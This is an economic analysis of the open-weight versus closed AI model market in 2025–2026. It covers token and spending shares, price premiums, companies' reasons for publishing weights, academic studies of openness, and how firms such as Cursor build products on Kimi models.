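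Some of the customers who were overpaying for GPT-4.1 could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model rather than an open-weight one. Nagle and Yue estimated that users of open-weight models would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more if those models disappeared, partly because closed developers sell cheap small models too, such as Google's Flash-Lite series.

The test of dominance also considers only price and benchmark scores. The longer lag on private tests suggests that public benchmarks overstate how well open-weight models perform, and they do not measure whether a service stays up or whether a lawyer will approve it. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and describe their estimate as the implicit value of whatever else customers care about, together with any mistakes customers make. Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, though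 he and Yue are open about their assumptions.

### Why OpenRouter differs from the rest of the market

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. If the token and spending shares cover the same period, a closed-model token cost about ten times as much, on average, as an open-weight one.

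| Where | When | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| US businesses (Menlo Ventures) | September 2025 | 11% | 6% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| US businesses (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| OpenRouter | late November 2026 | 78% | just over a quarter |

Vercel's customers have also moved toward open-weight models since June. By August, these models were processing 56% of Vercel's tokens (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

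OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models and switch between them. A bank with strict security rules is more likely to sign a contract directly with Anthropic or Microsoft, so its tokens don't appear in OpenRouter's data. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't appear there either, so the data undercount both kinds of use.

Agents account for most of the growth. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, OpenRouter classed 79% of its tokens as agent traffic, though agents made only 21% of the requests. Counting tokens therefore gives heavy weight to a few long automated jobs, where a low price per token saves the most.

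A single cheap model can dominate such a count. In the week to 7 December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processing 77.8 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5. The DeepSeek figure had fallen 28% in one week, which suggests that a few large users can move the totals.

The marketplace also handles little money. It processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, which would cost at most $35 million at its average price of $0.14 per million. That is about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly 1% of Menlo's total for enterprise AI. Most businesses do not yet buy open-weight models this way. The payments company Ramp found that 6.1% of its AI-buying customers paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026).

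Still, OpenRouter is a useful natural experiment because customers there can easily switch models. Open-weight models' share of spending on OpenRouter rose from 4% to more than a quarter in about a year, while their share of enterprise spending fell. Better open-weight models explain some of that rise, but enterprises could have bought the same models. So businesses probably stay with closed developers partly because switching takes work. But closed models still get most of the revenue even on OpenRouter, so many customers must want something those models offer.

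### What the premium buys

The most obvious reason businesses pay more for closed models is that these models do hard work better. On GDPval-AA v2, in which experts grade professional work, Mozilla reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap is wider in some specialised skills. In a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

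A modest difference in quality can justify a fivefold difference in price when a person has to check the result. Suppose an agent uses two million tokens on a programming task. At Menlo's average prices, this costs $0.26 with an open-weight model and $1.40 with a closed one. If the programmer checking the work costs $70 an hour, the $1.14 difference equals about a minute of their time, so the closed model is worth its higher price if it saves more than that in corrections.

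The calculation is different for a company that runs millions of routine tasks with nobody checking each one. Menlo's respondents each controlled about $10 million of AI spending on average. If one spent all of that on closed models at $0.70 per million tokens, the same number of tokens would cost less than $2 million at the open-weight price. The saving would pay for several engineers to manage the switch.

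Lambert argues in Interconnects that coding agents are the first large market where customers will keep paying a substantial premium for better models. Lambert thinks people who rely on these tools for work "will always pay more for the best" because the gain in output is obvious, and would pay $2,000 a month for them.

Businesses that pay the premium also get a complete product. A closed developer can design the model together with the software that lets it use tools and the computers that serve it. An open-weight model has to run on many companies' systems, and the model, software and computers usually come from different firms. Lambert compares paying for a closed model to buying an iPhone rather than putting up with small irritations on an Android phone.

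Menlo's figures give this argument some support. Businesses spend $34 billion a year on AI for programming, and $24 billion of it goes to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. But "always" is too strong. In January, agent use on OpenRouter cost $1.00 per million tokens, while use by people cost $0.82. By November, agent use cost $0.12 and use by people cost $0.41. Some of this drop comes from discounts on text that the model has already read, but developers also moved a lot of agent work to cheap open-weight models once those models could do it. Few of them could when Lambert was writing in early 2026.

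Companies can also build good coding products on someone else's weights, as Cognition did with Kimi K3. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, is another example, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Integration therefore doesn't require a closed model, although closed laboratories have so far made the most money from it.

Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, run with the research firm SlashData, gives the best view of the practical obstacles. In the survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production, where customers or staff depend on them, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

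| Challenge with open models | Developers who named it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |

Cost comes first among the reasons businesses pay for closed models, even though open-weight models are cheap. A host can charge $0.13 per million tokens because many customers keep its chips busy. A company that runs its own copy pays for the chips all day, even when nobody is using them. Renting the model from a host avoids paying for idle chips and removes much of the maintenance, but the company then needs to trust the host.

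Developers of closed models make compliance easier. Mozilla notes that they include by default an audited report on their security controls (SOC 2), terms that satisfy the American health-privacy law HIPAA, and a promise not to retain customers' data. A hospital could get the same protections with an open-weight model, but it would have to arrange them.

Mozilla blames the 12-point gap on tooling rather than capability. The survey partly supports this, since few developers complained about performance, and those who abandoned open models named operational problems more often than those who stayed did. But developers tend to choose models that can handle their tasks, so a company that used Claude because Kimi could not do the job may never have reported a problem with Kimi. Tooling and capability probably both contribute to the gap, with capability mattering most for the hardest jobs.

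Switching models costs money because companies tailor their instructions to one model and build software around its features. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that moving to an open model "may be cheaper" in the long run but costly at first. The $24.8 billion estimate does not subtract this cost.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, see evidence of lock-in on OpenRouter. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro that June were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who joined later. They think these early users stayed because they had found the first model that could do a particular job and built their systems around it. This is plausible, but enthusiasts who try a model in its first weeks may also be more loyal to begin with, and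 about 60% of the early users left within five months.

The biggest users seem able to change models easily. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cites Vercel's finding that teams making more than 10 million requests a month regularly use an average of 35 models, while teams making fewer than 1,000 use one. This makes switching costs a poor explanation for the largest customers' spending, though it doesn't rule them out, because adding a model for a new task is easier than replacing one that already works.

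Businesses pay some of the premium out of habit. Nagle and Yue recall the saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM, and they have met managers who wrongly believed an open model would expose their company's data to competitors.

Wariness of China may matter more. Businesses that buy open-weight models overwhelmingly choose Chinese ones, so a company unwilling to use those had few strong open-weight alternatives when Menlo ran its survey in September. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo came out later. If wariness of China explains much of the premium, these American models should win customers from closed developers, and that shift should show up in next year's surveys.

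### Spending is not the same as value

A business that pays $0.13 instead of $0.70 for the same result saves $0.57, but the AI market shrinks by the same amount. Spending therefore understates what cheap models are worth to their users. It also leaves out companies that host their own models, because they pay for chips and electricity rather than tokens.

Menlo's figures put a rough upper limit of nearly $20 billion a year on what American businesses save by using open-weight models. By September 2026, they used about 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens a month, which cost roughly $380 million a month, or $4.5 billion a year. At the average closed price of $0.70 per million tokens, the same usage would have cost about $24 billion a year. The true saving must be well below the limit, because many of these jobs would not be worth doing at the closed price, and customers could have used cheap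 closed models for others. For the same reasons, Nagle and Yue's reverse calculation for 2025 produced a small number.

Users of closed models also gain value that revenue doesn't measure. A firm that pays Anthropic $1.40 to save a programmer an hour keeps nearly all the benefit, while Anthropic's revenue includes only the $1.40. The 4% share fairly measures who gets paid for models, but nobody has a comparable measure of who creates the most value.

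In a forecast for the next five to ten years, Lambert expects open models to generate more total revenue than OpenAI and Anthropic, though that revenue would be divided among many hosts, toolmakers and firms that customise models. So far, enterprise AI spending has shifted towards the three large laboratories, whose share rose from 50% to 69% in a year.

### How a cheap model can limit the price of an expensive one

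Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". For example, suppose a firm thinks a closed model's output is worth $1.00 per million tokens and an open-weight model's output is worth $0.60. If the open-weight model costs $0.13, choosing it leaves the firm $0.47 better off. To win the firm's business, the closed developer must leave it at least as well off, which means charging no more than $0.53.

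Suppose a better open-weight model comes out, worth $0.80 to the firm at the same price of $0.13. The closed developer's price limit drops to $0.33. If the developer cuts its price to that level, the firm has no reason to switch, and the open-weight model brings in no revenue even though its release saved the firm money. The limit rises again when the closed developer improves its own model. This helps explain how OpenAI could charge $5.00 per million input tokens for GPT-5.5 while DeepSeek charged $0.14 for V4 Flash (list prices from Fortune, 2026).

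There is little evidence that open-weight models are pushing closed prices down. Menlo's token and spending shares imply that the average closed price in September 2025 was around $0.87, since open-weight models made up 11% of tokens, at $0.45, and 6% of spending. The closed price has since fallen by about a fifth, to $0.70, while the open-weight price has fallen by more than two-thirds, so any effect on closed prices has been small.

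OpenRouter's average price fell much faster, by 84% between January and November 2026. But 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) attributes only about 3% of the decline to new models with lower launch prices, compared with 33% to reuse of stored text and 28% to customers' moves to cheaper open-weight models. On this marketplace, open-weight models have lowered the average price mostly because customers switched to them, not because they forced closed developers to cut prices. A closed developer can also respond by offering a better model at the old price, which would not show up in these figures.

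The limit can also loosen. In August, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first list-price increase by an open developer. Competing hosts can undercut DeepSeek, but none can keep charging less than the model costs to run.

Investors' reactions to new models offer another kind of evidence. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) studied 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025 (23 open-weight and 24 closed). It tracked American bond yields, the annual return that investors receive for lending, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. Many of these periods overlap, so Björkegren used a regression to estimate how each kind of release separately affected yields on each day, relative to the general trend, and then added up the daily effects.

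Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open-weight ones. The difference between the two is statistically strong, but the rise around open-weight releases is less certain and, in some checks, hard to distinguish from the trend. A model's distance from the frontier doesn't explain the pattern, and neither does Chinese origin among open-weight models.

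Björkegren suggests that open-weight models might lead many ordinary firms to borrow and invest, which would push yields up. Investors might also expect such models to bring faster growth or greater danger. With only 47 events, the result could also reflect unrelated economic news that happened to fall near the releases.

Share prices would be a more direct test of whether open-weight models threaten closed developers' profits, but the results are inconclusive. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones. Much of the difference was not statistically significant, and over the full period Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open-weight releases. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most to lose, were not publicly traded at the time.

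## Why do companies give weights away?

Most companies that publish weights earn their money from chips, cloud computing, advertising or other businesses, or from running the published model for people who don't want to run it themselves. They give up some income from the model and hope to earn more from these other sources. Most leading laboratories keep their weights private because, as Fortune (2025) explains, rivals can copy an open model, fine-tune it, or turn the technology behind it into a cheap commodity.

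### What the publishers sell instead

Nvidia makes the chips that run most AI models. Chips and models are complements, meaning that demand for one rises when the other gets cheaper. Suppose a hospital has $1 million a year for an AI system, and a closed developer would charge $600,000 of that for its model. If a free model does the job, the hospital can spend all of it on computing. In Interconnects, Lambert calls this "the one great reason to be open" and sees no other company with a reason as obvious. Nvidia also learns what people who build on open models will need next.

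Closed developers buy chips too, so Nvidia may gain little when a customer simply moves from Claude to Kimi. Artzi suggests that Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because it is safer when many firms train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Microsoft is big enough, and Patience expects its Maia 300 chip, due in 2027, to make it less dependent on Nvidia. Still, free models don't tie anyone to Nvidia. Meta released Muse Spark Open with optimisations for chips from AMD, Apple and Intel as well.

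Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers. When a customer runs Claude in Amazon's cloud, Anthropic gets a share of the money, but when the customer runs Ergo, Amazon can keep it all. Alibaba lets anyone download most Qwen models and charges customers who want to run them on Alibaba Cloud. Other clouds can host these models too, which is presumably why Ergo's licence requires larger companies to negotiate with Amazon before reselling access.

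Moonshot and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, had no large existing business to bring them customers. Lambert points out that one good open release can win a lot of users without a marketing campaign or contracts with large companies. Both firms then sell subscriptions to a hosted version for programming. Demand is very high even though the models are open, because most people would rather pay for a cheap service than work out how to run a model. Lambert thinks this holds while the customers are mostly individuals or firms that pay per employee. A company with a huge bill has more reason to shop around for a host. Moonshot protects itself a little by launching on its own platform first, as it did with Kimi K3.

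The Allen Institute for AI has no such product to sell. It is a non-profit founded by the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and it publishes Olmo's data and code so that other researchers can check and repeat its work. It still needs money for computing, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia pledged $152 million for its open models, about half each. So even the clearest case of releasing models for public benefit depends partly on a chip company's commercial interests.

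### Does the Chinese state pay for open models?

Chinese public money pays for some of the work. Investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu in 2025, and several Chinese cities give AI firms vouchers towards their computing costs. Outsiders don't know how much of the cost of training Kimi or DeepSeek came from public money.

Artzi thinks an industrial policy is likely because China has often subsidised young industries it considers strategic. But Artzi says it is probably impossible to tell how much the Chinese laboratories depend on the state, since private and public money are hard to separate in China.

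Subsidies would help explain how these companies can afford to train models, but not why they publish the weights, since a government can support a closed model just as easily. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, so if Beijing does want Chinese companies to publish their weights, it doesn't require this of every model. State support matters mainly because, if it is large, Chinese open-weight models could keep coming for years even if they lose money.

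### Meta, from Llama to Muse Wonder

Meta became the best-known publisher of weights partly by accident. It intended the first Llama, in early 2023, only for researchers, but the weights leaked, and developers adopted the model because it was free and among the best available (Fortune, 2024). That summer Meta chose to release Llama 2 openly, saying its teams would learn from how other people used the model and fix the weaknesses they found (Fortune, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted it would soon be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

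Meta could give Llama's weights away because it makes its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not hurt Meta's revenue as it would hurt a closed developer's. A free model could also hurt closed developers by giving their customers an alternative, and it made programmers familiar with Meta's technology.

Google had used a similar strategy with the Android operating system and the Chrome browser. Lambert quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who wrote in 2011 that Google was giving away every product that stood between its search business and the public. But an extra copy of Chrome costs Google almost nothing, while staying near the front in AI costs billions of dollars. Lambert doubts that many companies can follow this strategy for long.

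Meta grew more cautious about releasing weights. In July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter on "superintelligence" that suggested Meta would think carefully about what to open, as Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter* notes. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark through its own apps and an API and kept the weights private.

Four months later, on 10 August, Meta changed course again. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time. Zuckerberg presented the move as a contest with China. He opposed restricting access to foreign open models and wanted the US government to remove obstacles for American ones.

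His essay of the same day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, also makes a moral argument. Zuckerberg writes that a superintelligent lawyer would give one person an unfair advantage in court if nobody else had one, but would make justice fairer than it is today if everyone did. He concludes that spreading AI widely is safer than leaving it with a few companies or governments.

The essay also suits Meta's interests. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which benefits a company that is behind.

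Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 and kept it closed. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the model promised in August. Meta had promised to open its best model, but by the time it did, that model was its second best. The licence also limits commercial use, so Chen's (2026) headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, is a fair summary.

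Patience observes that Meta makes no money directly from either model. It runs an API for developers, but it has no cloud business and no sales force for large companies. Muse Spark Open will also be good enough for many customers that Muse Wonder would need. Meta's closed model is therefore probably worth more inside Meta's own apps, where the company can use it to offer something that competitors cannot copy.

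### Selling the best model and publishing the next

OpenAI did much the same a year earlier. On 5 August 2025, it published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Two days later, it launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private. OpenAI probably lost few sales to gpt-oss, because some of the people who wanted it had data they could not send to an outside company.

| Developer | Kept closed | Published |
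|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 and later flagship models | gpt-oss |
| Google | Gemini | Gemma |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark Open, Muse Glimmer |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Many other Qwen models |
| Moonshot | No stronger model on sale | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

This is now common among large companies, but Moonshot still publishes its best model. The difference probably comes from how close a developer is to the frontier and what else it sells. Few customers would pay a high price for a closed model that is three months behind Claude, so Moonshot gives up less by publishing than Anthropic would. If this is right, Moonshot should become less generous as it catches up. The stricter licence for Kimi K3 is a small step in that direction.

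### Do the benefits cover the costs?

Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure what companies gain from being open in *Competing for the Future of AI*. They studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They counted the developers on Hugging Face who built on each model each month, and took test scores and prices from Artificial Analysis.

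They also gave each model an openness score from 0 to 1, which is the average of six marks for the weights, the licence, information about the training data and the architecture, how easily others can fine-tune the model, and how easily they can run it. Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.92 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42.

Their economic model has two stages. The owner of an AI model decides how open to make it, and developers then choose which one to build on. In the estimates for the second stage, a small increase in openness raises the logarithm of a model's share of developers, relative to the share who use none of these models, at a rate of

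6.45 − 14.92 × *q*,

where *q* is the model's test score on a scale from 0 to 1. At the median score of 0.17, raising one of the six marks by half a point increases this relative share by almost 40%. The benefit disappears at a score of about 0.43, and above that, more openness goes with fewer developers. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models are too large for most people to run themselves, so openness helps less. That would be another reason to publish a weaker model and sell the best one.

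Openness can also help a company improve its next model, because developers who build on the current one produce fine-tuning methods and training examples and discover faults. Jamison and Yu estimate that 100 more developers are associated with a rise of 0.05 in the next model's score. That is large compared with the average score of about 0.25, but the estimate rests on only 62 pairs of successive models and is weak by the usual statistical standards.

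Nobody can observe directly what openness costs a company, so Jamison and Yu infer it. They assume that each owner chose the most profitable level. At that level, the cost of being slightly more open must equal

*value of the developers gained now* + *value of the better model gained later*.

The estimated short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs, so the companies must expect to recover the rest later. Only Alibaba shows a clear short-term gain, which makes sense because it can sell hosting immediately. The estimated gains for Meta and Mistral are close to zero. DeepSeek's estimate is so uncertain that its gain could be zero or larger than Alibaba's.

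The "less than half" figure depends heavily on the method. Jamison and Yu calculated the costs by assuming that each developer who adopts a model is worth 2.5 units to its owner. When they used those costs to estimate the same value, they got 0.03, about an eightieth of their assumption. The calculation became unstable when they tried to make the two numbers agree. Future benefits still dominated when they assumed 1 or 5 units instead, so the general conclusion is more reliable than the figure.

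A bigger problem is the assumption that every owner maximises its profit. Under that assumption, any openness that short-term profits cannot explain looks like an investment in the future, but some of it could come from principle, politics or bad judgement. The scores for openness are also debatable. DeepSeek-R1 got half marks for its licence, although DeepSeek released it under the standard MIT licence, which should earn full marks under the study's rules.

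All 95 models had public weights and got full marks for them, so the study compares more and less generous open-weight releases. It cannot show how much a company loses by publishing weights instead of keeping them closed.

### When openness helps a developer keep its customers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, use a theoretical game to work out when openness is profitable. They want to explain choices such as Meta's switch to a closed Muse Spark and OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. The game has three players:

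- An established developer has the only AI model in the first period. It chooses how open to be and whether to charge a high or a low fee for each unit of use.
- A customer, such as a company that makes a coding tool, adapts the model and sells a product based on it. It decides how much work to put into this.
- A newcomer offers a rival model at the low fee in the second period. The customer then stays or switches, whichever is more profitable.

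Openness makes the established developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the customer does more with it and pays more in fees. But some of the published tools and technical details also help the customer adapt the newcomer's model, which Xu and colleagues call a public spillover. Experience instead favors the model the customer has already used a great deal, because the customer knows its quirks and can keep adapting it cheaply.

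In the equations, the spillover divides the cost of adapting the newcomer's model by 1 + *η*, where *η* is the established developer's openness in the first period. Experience divides the cost of staying by 1 + *kQ*, where *Q* is how much the customer used the model and *k* is how much it learned per unit of use. Both developers offer the same terms in the second period, so the customer stays if *kQ* is at least *η*.

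Xu and colleagues illustrate the game with a customer who earns 5 per unit of use and a fee of either 2.5 or 0.5. Solving it with their numbers for three values of *k* gives these results:

| *k* | Most profitable strategy | First-period fee | Openness, as a share of the maximum | Customer in the second period | Developer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 100% | Switches | 7.8 |
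| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 22% | Stays | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 86% | Stays | 9.0 |

When the customer learns little from using the model, keeping that customer is expensive, so the developer opens the model completely, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave. When the customer learns somewhat more, keeping it becomes worthwhile, and the developer holds back information that would help the newcomer. When the customer learns a lot, the developer charges little at first so that the customer uses the model heavily. By the second period, the customer has so much experience with the model that the developer can be fairly open and still keep the customer.

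A law that forced the developer to be fully open could therefore backfire. In the last case, the customer would leave in the second period, so the developer would no longer have a reason to charge a low fee in the first. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when the losses from the higher fee exceed the benefits of openness. With the numbers above, this happens only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with other models.

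The game describes documentation, tools and licences better than it describes free weights. In the game, the customer pays the developer's fee however open the developer is, but in reality a customer can get an open-weight model from another host or run it without paying the developer. The licences for Ergo and Kimi K3 limit competition from other hosts, which brings their owners closer to the developer's position in the game. The game also assumes that rival models are about equally capable and that the developer earns its money from fees, so it fits Alibaba's hosting business well but Meta poorly.

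### Can open development pay for itself?

Lambert wrote in March 2026 that very few businesses had a financial reason to build open models and that most were acting out of "hope, principle, or generosity". He expected companies to become less open and the number developing the best open models to fall to a few as money ran short. Artzi explains that free software is a poor guide to open models because programmers can donate their labour to a software project, but somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity to train a model.

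The leading companies spend enormous sums on AI. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), Zuckerberg recalls Meta committing "like $100 billion, $200 billion" at the end of 2025, before he had seen the models it would produce. Few companies could take such a risk, though the sum isn't the price of one model, since much of it buys data centres that Meta can use for years.

An open developer can spend far less if it is willing to follow the leaders, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, but its costs will still rise if the leaders keep spending more. If the allegations of distillation are true, closed developers are also paying part of the cost of open models, and open developers will have to spend more as closed developers get better at preventing distillation.

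More companies have published large models since Lambert wrote, which counts against his forecast. Meta is publishing them again, and Amazon now does too. Reflection AI, an American start-up that raised $2 billion in 2025 from investors including Nvidia, now publishes the weights of its model Beam. This doesn't show that open models pay for themselves, because Meta and Amazon can cover the cost from their other businesses and Reflection can spend its investors' money.

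Moonshot is a better test because it has no older business to fund it. Menlo's figures imply that American businesses spend about $2.8 billion a year on Kimi models. That would be a substantial income for Moonshot, but the figures don't separate its share from that of other companies that host Kimi. Moonshot demands an agreement with large hosts, which suggests that it wants a bigger share.

Companies that pay for open models out of other income can also change their minds quickly, as Meta did twice in 2026. Lambert also worried about Qwen, the leading family of small, easily customised models, because several important team members had left.

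Lambert proposes building small models that do one to three tasks extremely well instead of chasing the closed laboratories. An agent such as Claude Code could hand repetitive work to these models, and Lambert thinks they could be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper than the best closed models. They would also cost much less to train, so a developer could afford them without advertising income like Meta's. In March, Lambert knew of almost nobody seriously trying this.

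## Who builds on open weights?

Software companies of every size build products on open-weight models, usually with help from other firms that store the weights, run them or train them further. Anyone can enter this business, but much of the activity involves a few companies. In February 2026, 69% of new derivative models were based on a single Chinese model family, Alibaba's Qwen. Since August, larger companies have agreed to buy two of the best-known suppliers, Hugging Face and OpenRouter.

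### From a file to a product

A developer that publishes weights usually uploads them to Hugging Face, which has more than 18 million users and holds over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Public models are free to download. Hugging Face earns most of its money from cloud services, such as private versions of the site and computers on which customers can run models (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*). Nvidia is buying the company for $12.93 billion, or about 86 times revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*), which implies a fairly small business with revenue of around $150 million a year.

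Model weights need a program to run them. Many companies use vLLM, a free program that began at the University of California, Berkeley. It handles many people's requests at once, which keeps expensive chips busy. The software company Red Hat sells a tested version with support. Hugging Face maintains another free program, Transformers, which researchers often use to load and fine-tune models.

A company without its own chips can pay an inference provider such as Fireworks AI to run a model, either by the token or by time on its machines. Fireworks also sells fine-tuning, so a customer can adapt a model and run it there. *Own your specialized intelligence* lists Uber, Samsung and Cursor among Fireworks' customers. The company announces $1 billion in annual recurring revenue (current sales projected over a year) in *Kimi K3 is competitive with Fable; Kimi K3 + Fable is SoTA*. That is more than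 six times Hugging Face's revenue, though Fireworks must spend much of it on computing. Running other people's weights seems to bring in far more money than distributing them.

Routers such as OpenRouter (2026) send each request to a suitable model or host. In 2025, OpenRouter kept about 5% of what its customers spent. At most $1.8 billion a year now passes through it, which at that rate would bring in no more than $90 million. Fireworks also tried routing in its own test of over 1,000 agent tasks. It divided the work between Kimi K3 and the closed model Fable 5 and completed 93% of the tasks, more than either model completed alone. Kimi was better at command-line work and symbolic mathematics, and Fable was better at web tasks and charts. Fireworks sells access to Kimi, so it had a commercial interest in publishing this result.

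The last firm in the chain makes the application and usually charges a subscription. Its customers may be several contracts away from the model's developer. Three days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft's cloud customers could use the model on Microsoft's platform, with Fireworks as the supplier.

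### How Cursor built its coding model

Cursor sells an editor in which AI writes and changes code. In March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2, to more than a million daily users, according to the investor Tunguz. Cursor didn't mention Moonshot at the launch, but outsiders soon worked out that Composer 2 was derived from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* credits the discovery to users who spotted references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits it to Moonshot's staff.

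In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described each company's role. Moonshot had trained and published Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued the model's general training and then added a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Fireworks supplied the platform for the reinforcement learning and for running the model. Cursor then put the finished model into its editor, a modified version of Microsoft's open-source VS Code.

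Cursor's Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot used to train the base. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, the total would then be close to what OpenAI used for GPT-4, a large amount for a company that makes an editor. The Decoder reports that the base accounted for a quarter of the pretraining computation only, which would make the total harder to work out.

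Programmers pay Cursor, and Cursor pays Fireworks. Cursor also gets its commercial licence for Kimi through Fireworks, so some of the money presumably reaches Moonshot. That agreement may explain why Cursor felt free to leave out Kimi's name. The public licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required large commercial products to display the name.

Cursor wanted its own model because Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it resold, were also its competitors. Their cheap flat-rate plans for programmers left Cursor little room to set its own prices. Tunguz reports that Cursor's Composer 2 came close to the best models at an eighth of the price. Few American open models were available to build on, and the leading ones were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for the leading Chinese ones.

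Cursor may not need Kimi for much longer. In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor began training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. SpaceX completed the purchase in August. In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that Cursor planned to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Open weights let Cursor start making models before it could afford to train one from scratch. Moonshot got some income and good publicity from Cursor's use of Kimi, but perhaps not a lasting customer.

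### What the ATOM Report counts

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tried to measure the overall use of open-weight models. They track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and exclude other systems, such as image generators. Hugging Face gave them monthly download figures for six leading developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since then, their own program has recorded the cumulative downloads of every public model each day. They assign each model to the country or region where its developer is headquartered.

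| Developer's region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |
| Total | 339 million | 2.04 billion | 6 times |

Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025, almost entirely because of Qwen. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama had 476 million. Together the two families account for about 70% of the total.

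About three-quarters of all downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, small enough to run on one graphics card or a good laptop. Amazon's Ergo is more than a hundred times that size. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many small sizes, and in February 2026 six small Qwen 3 models drew 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the combined 32.8 million for all models from six other developers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion weights, with 47% of downloads.

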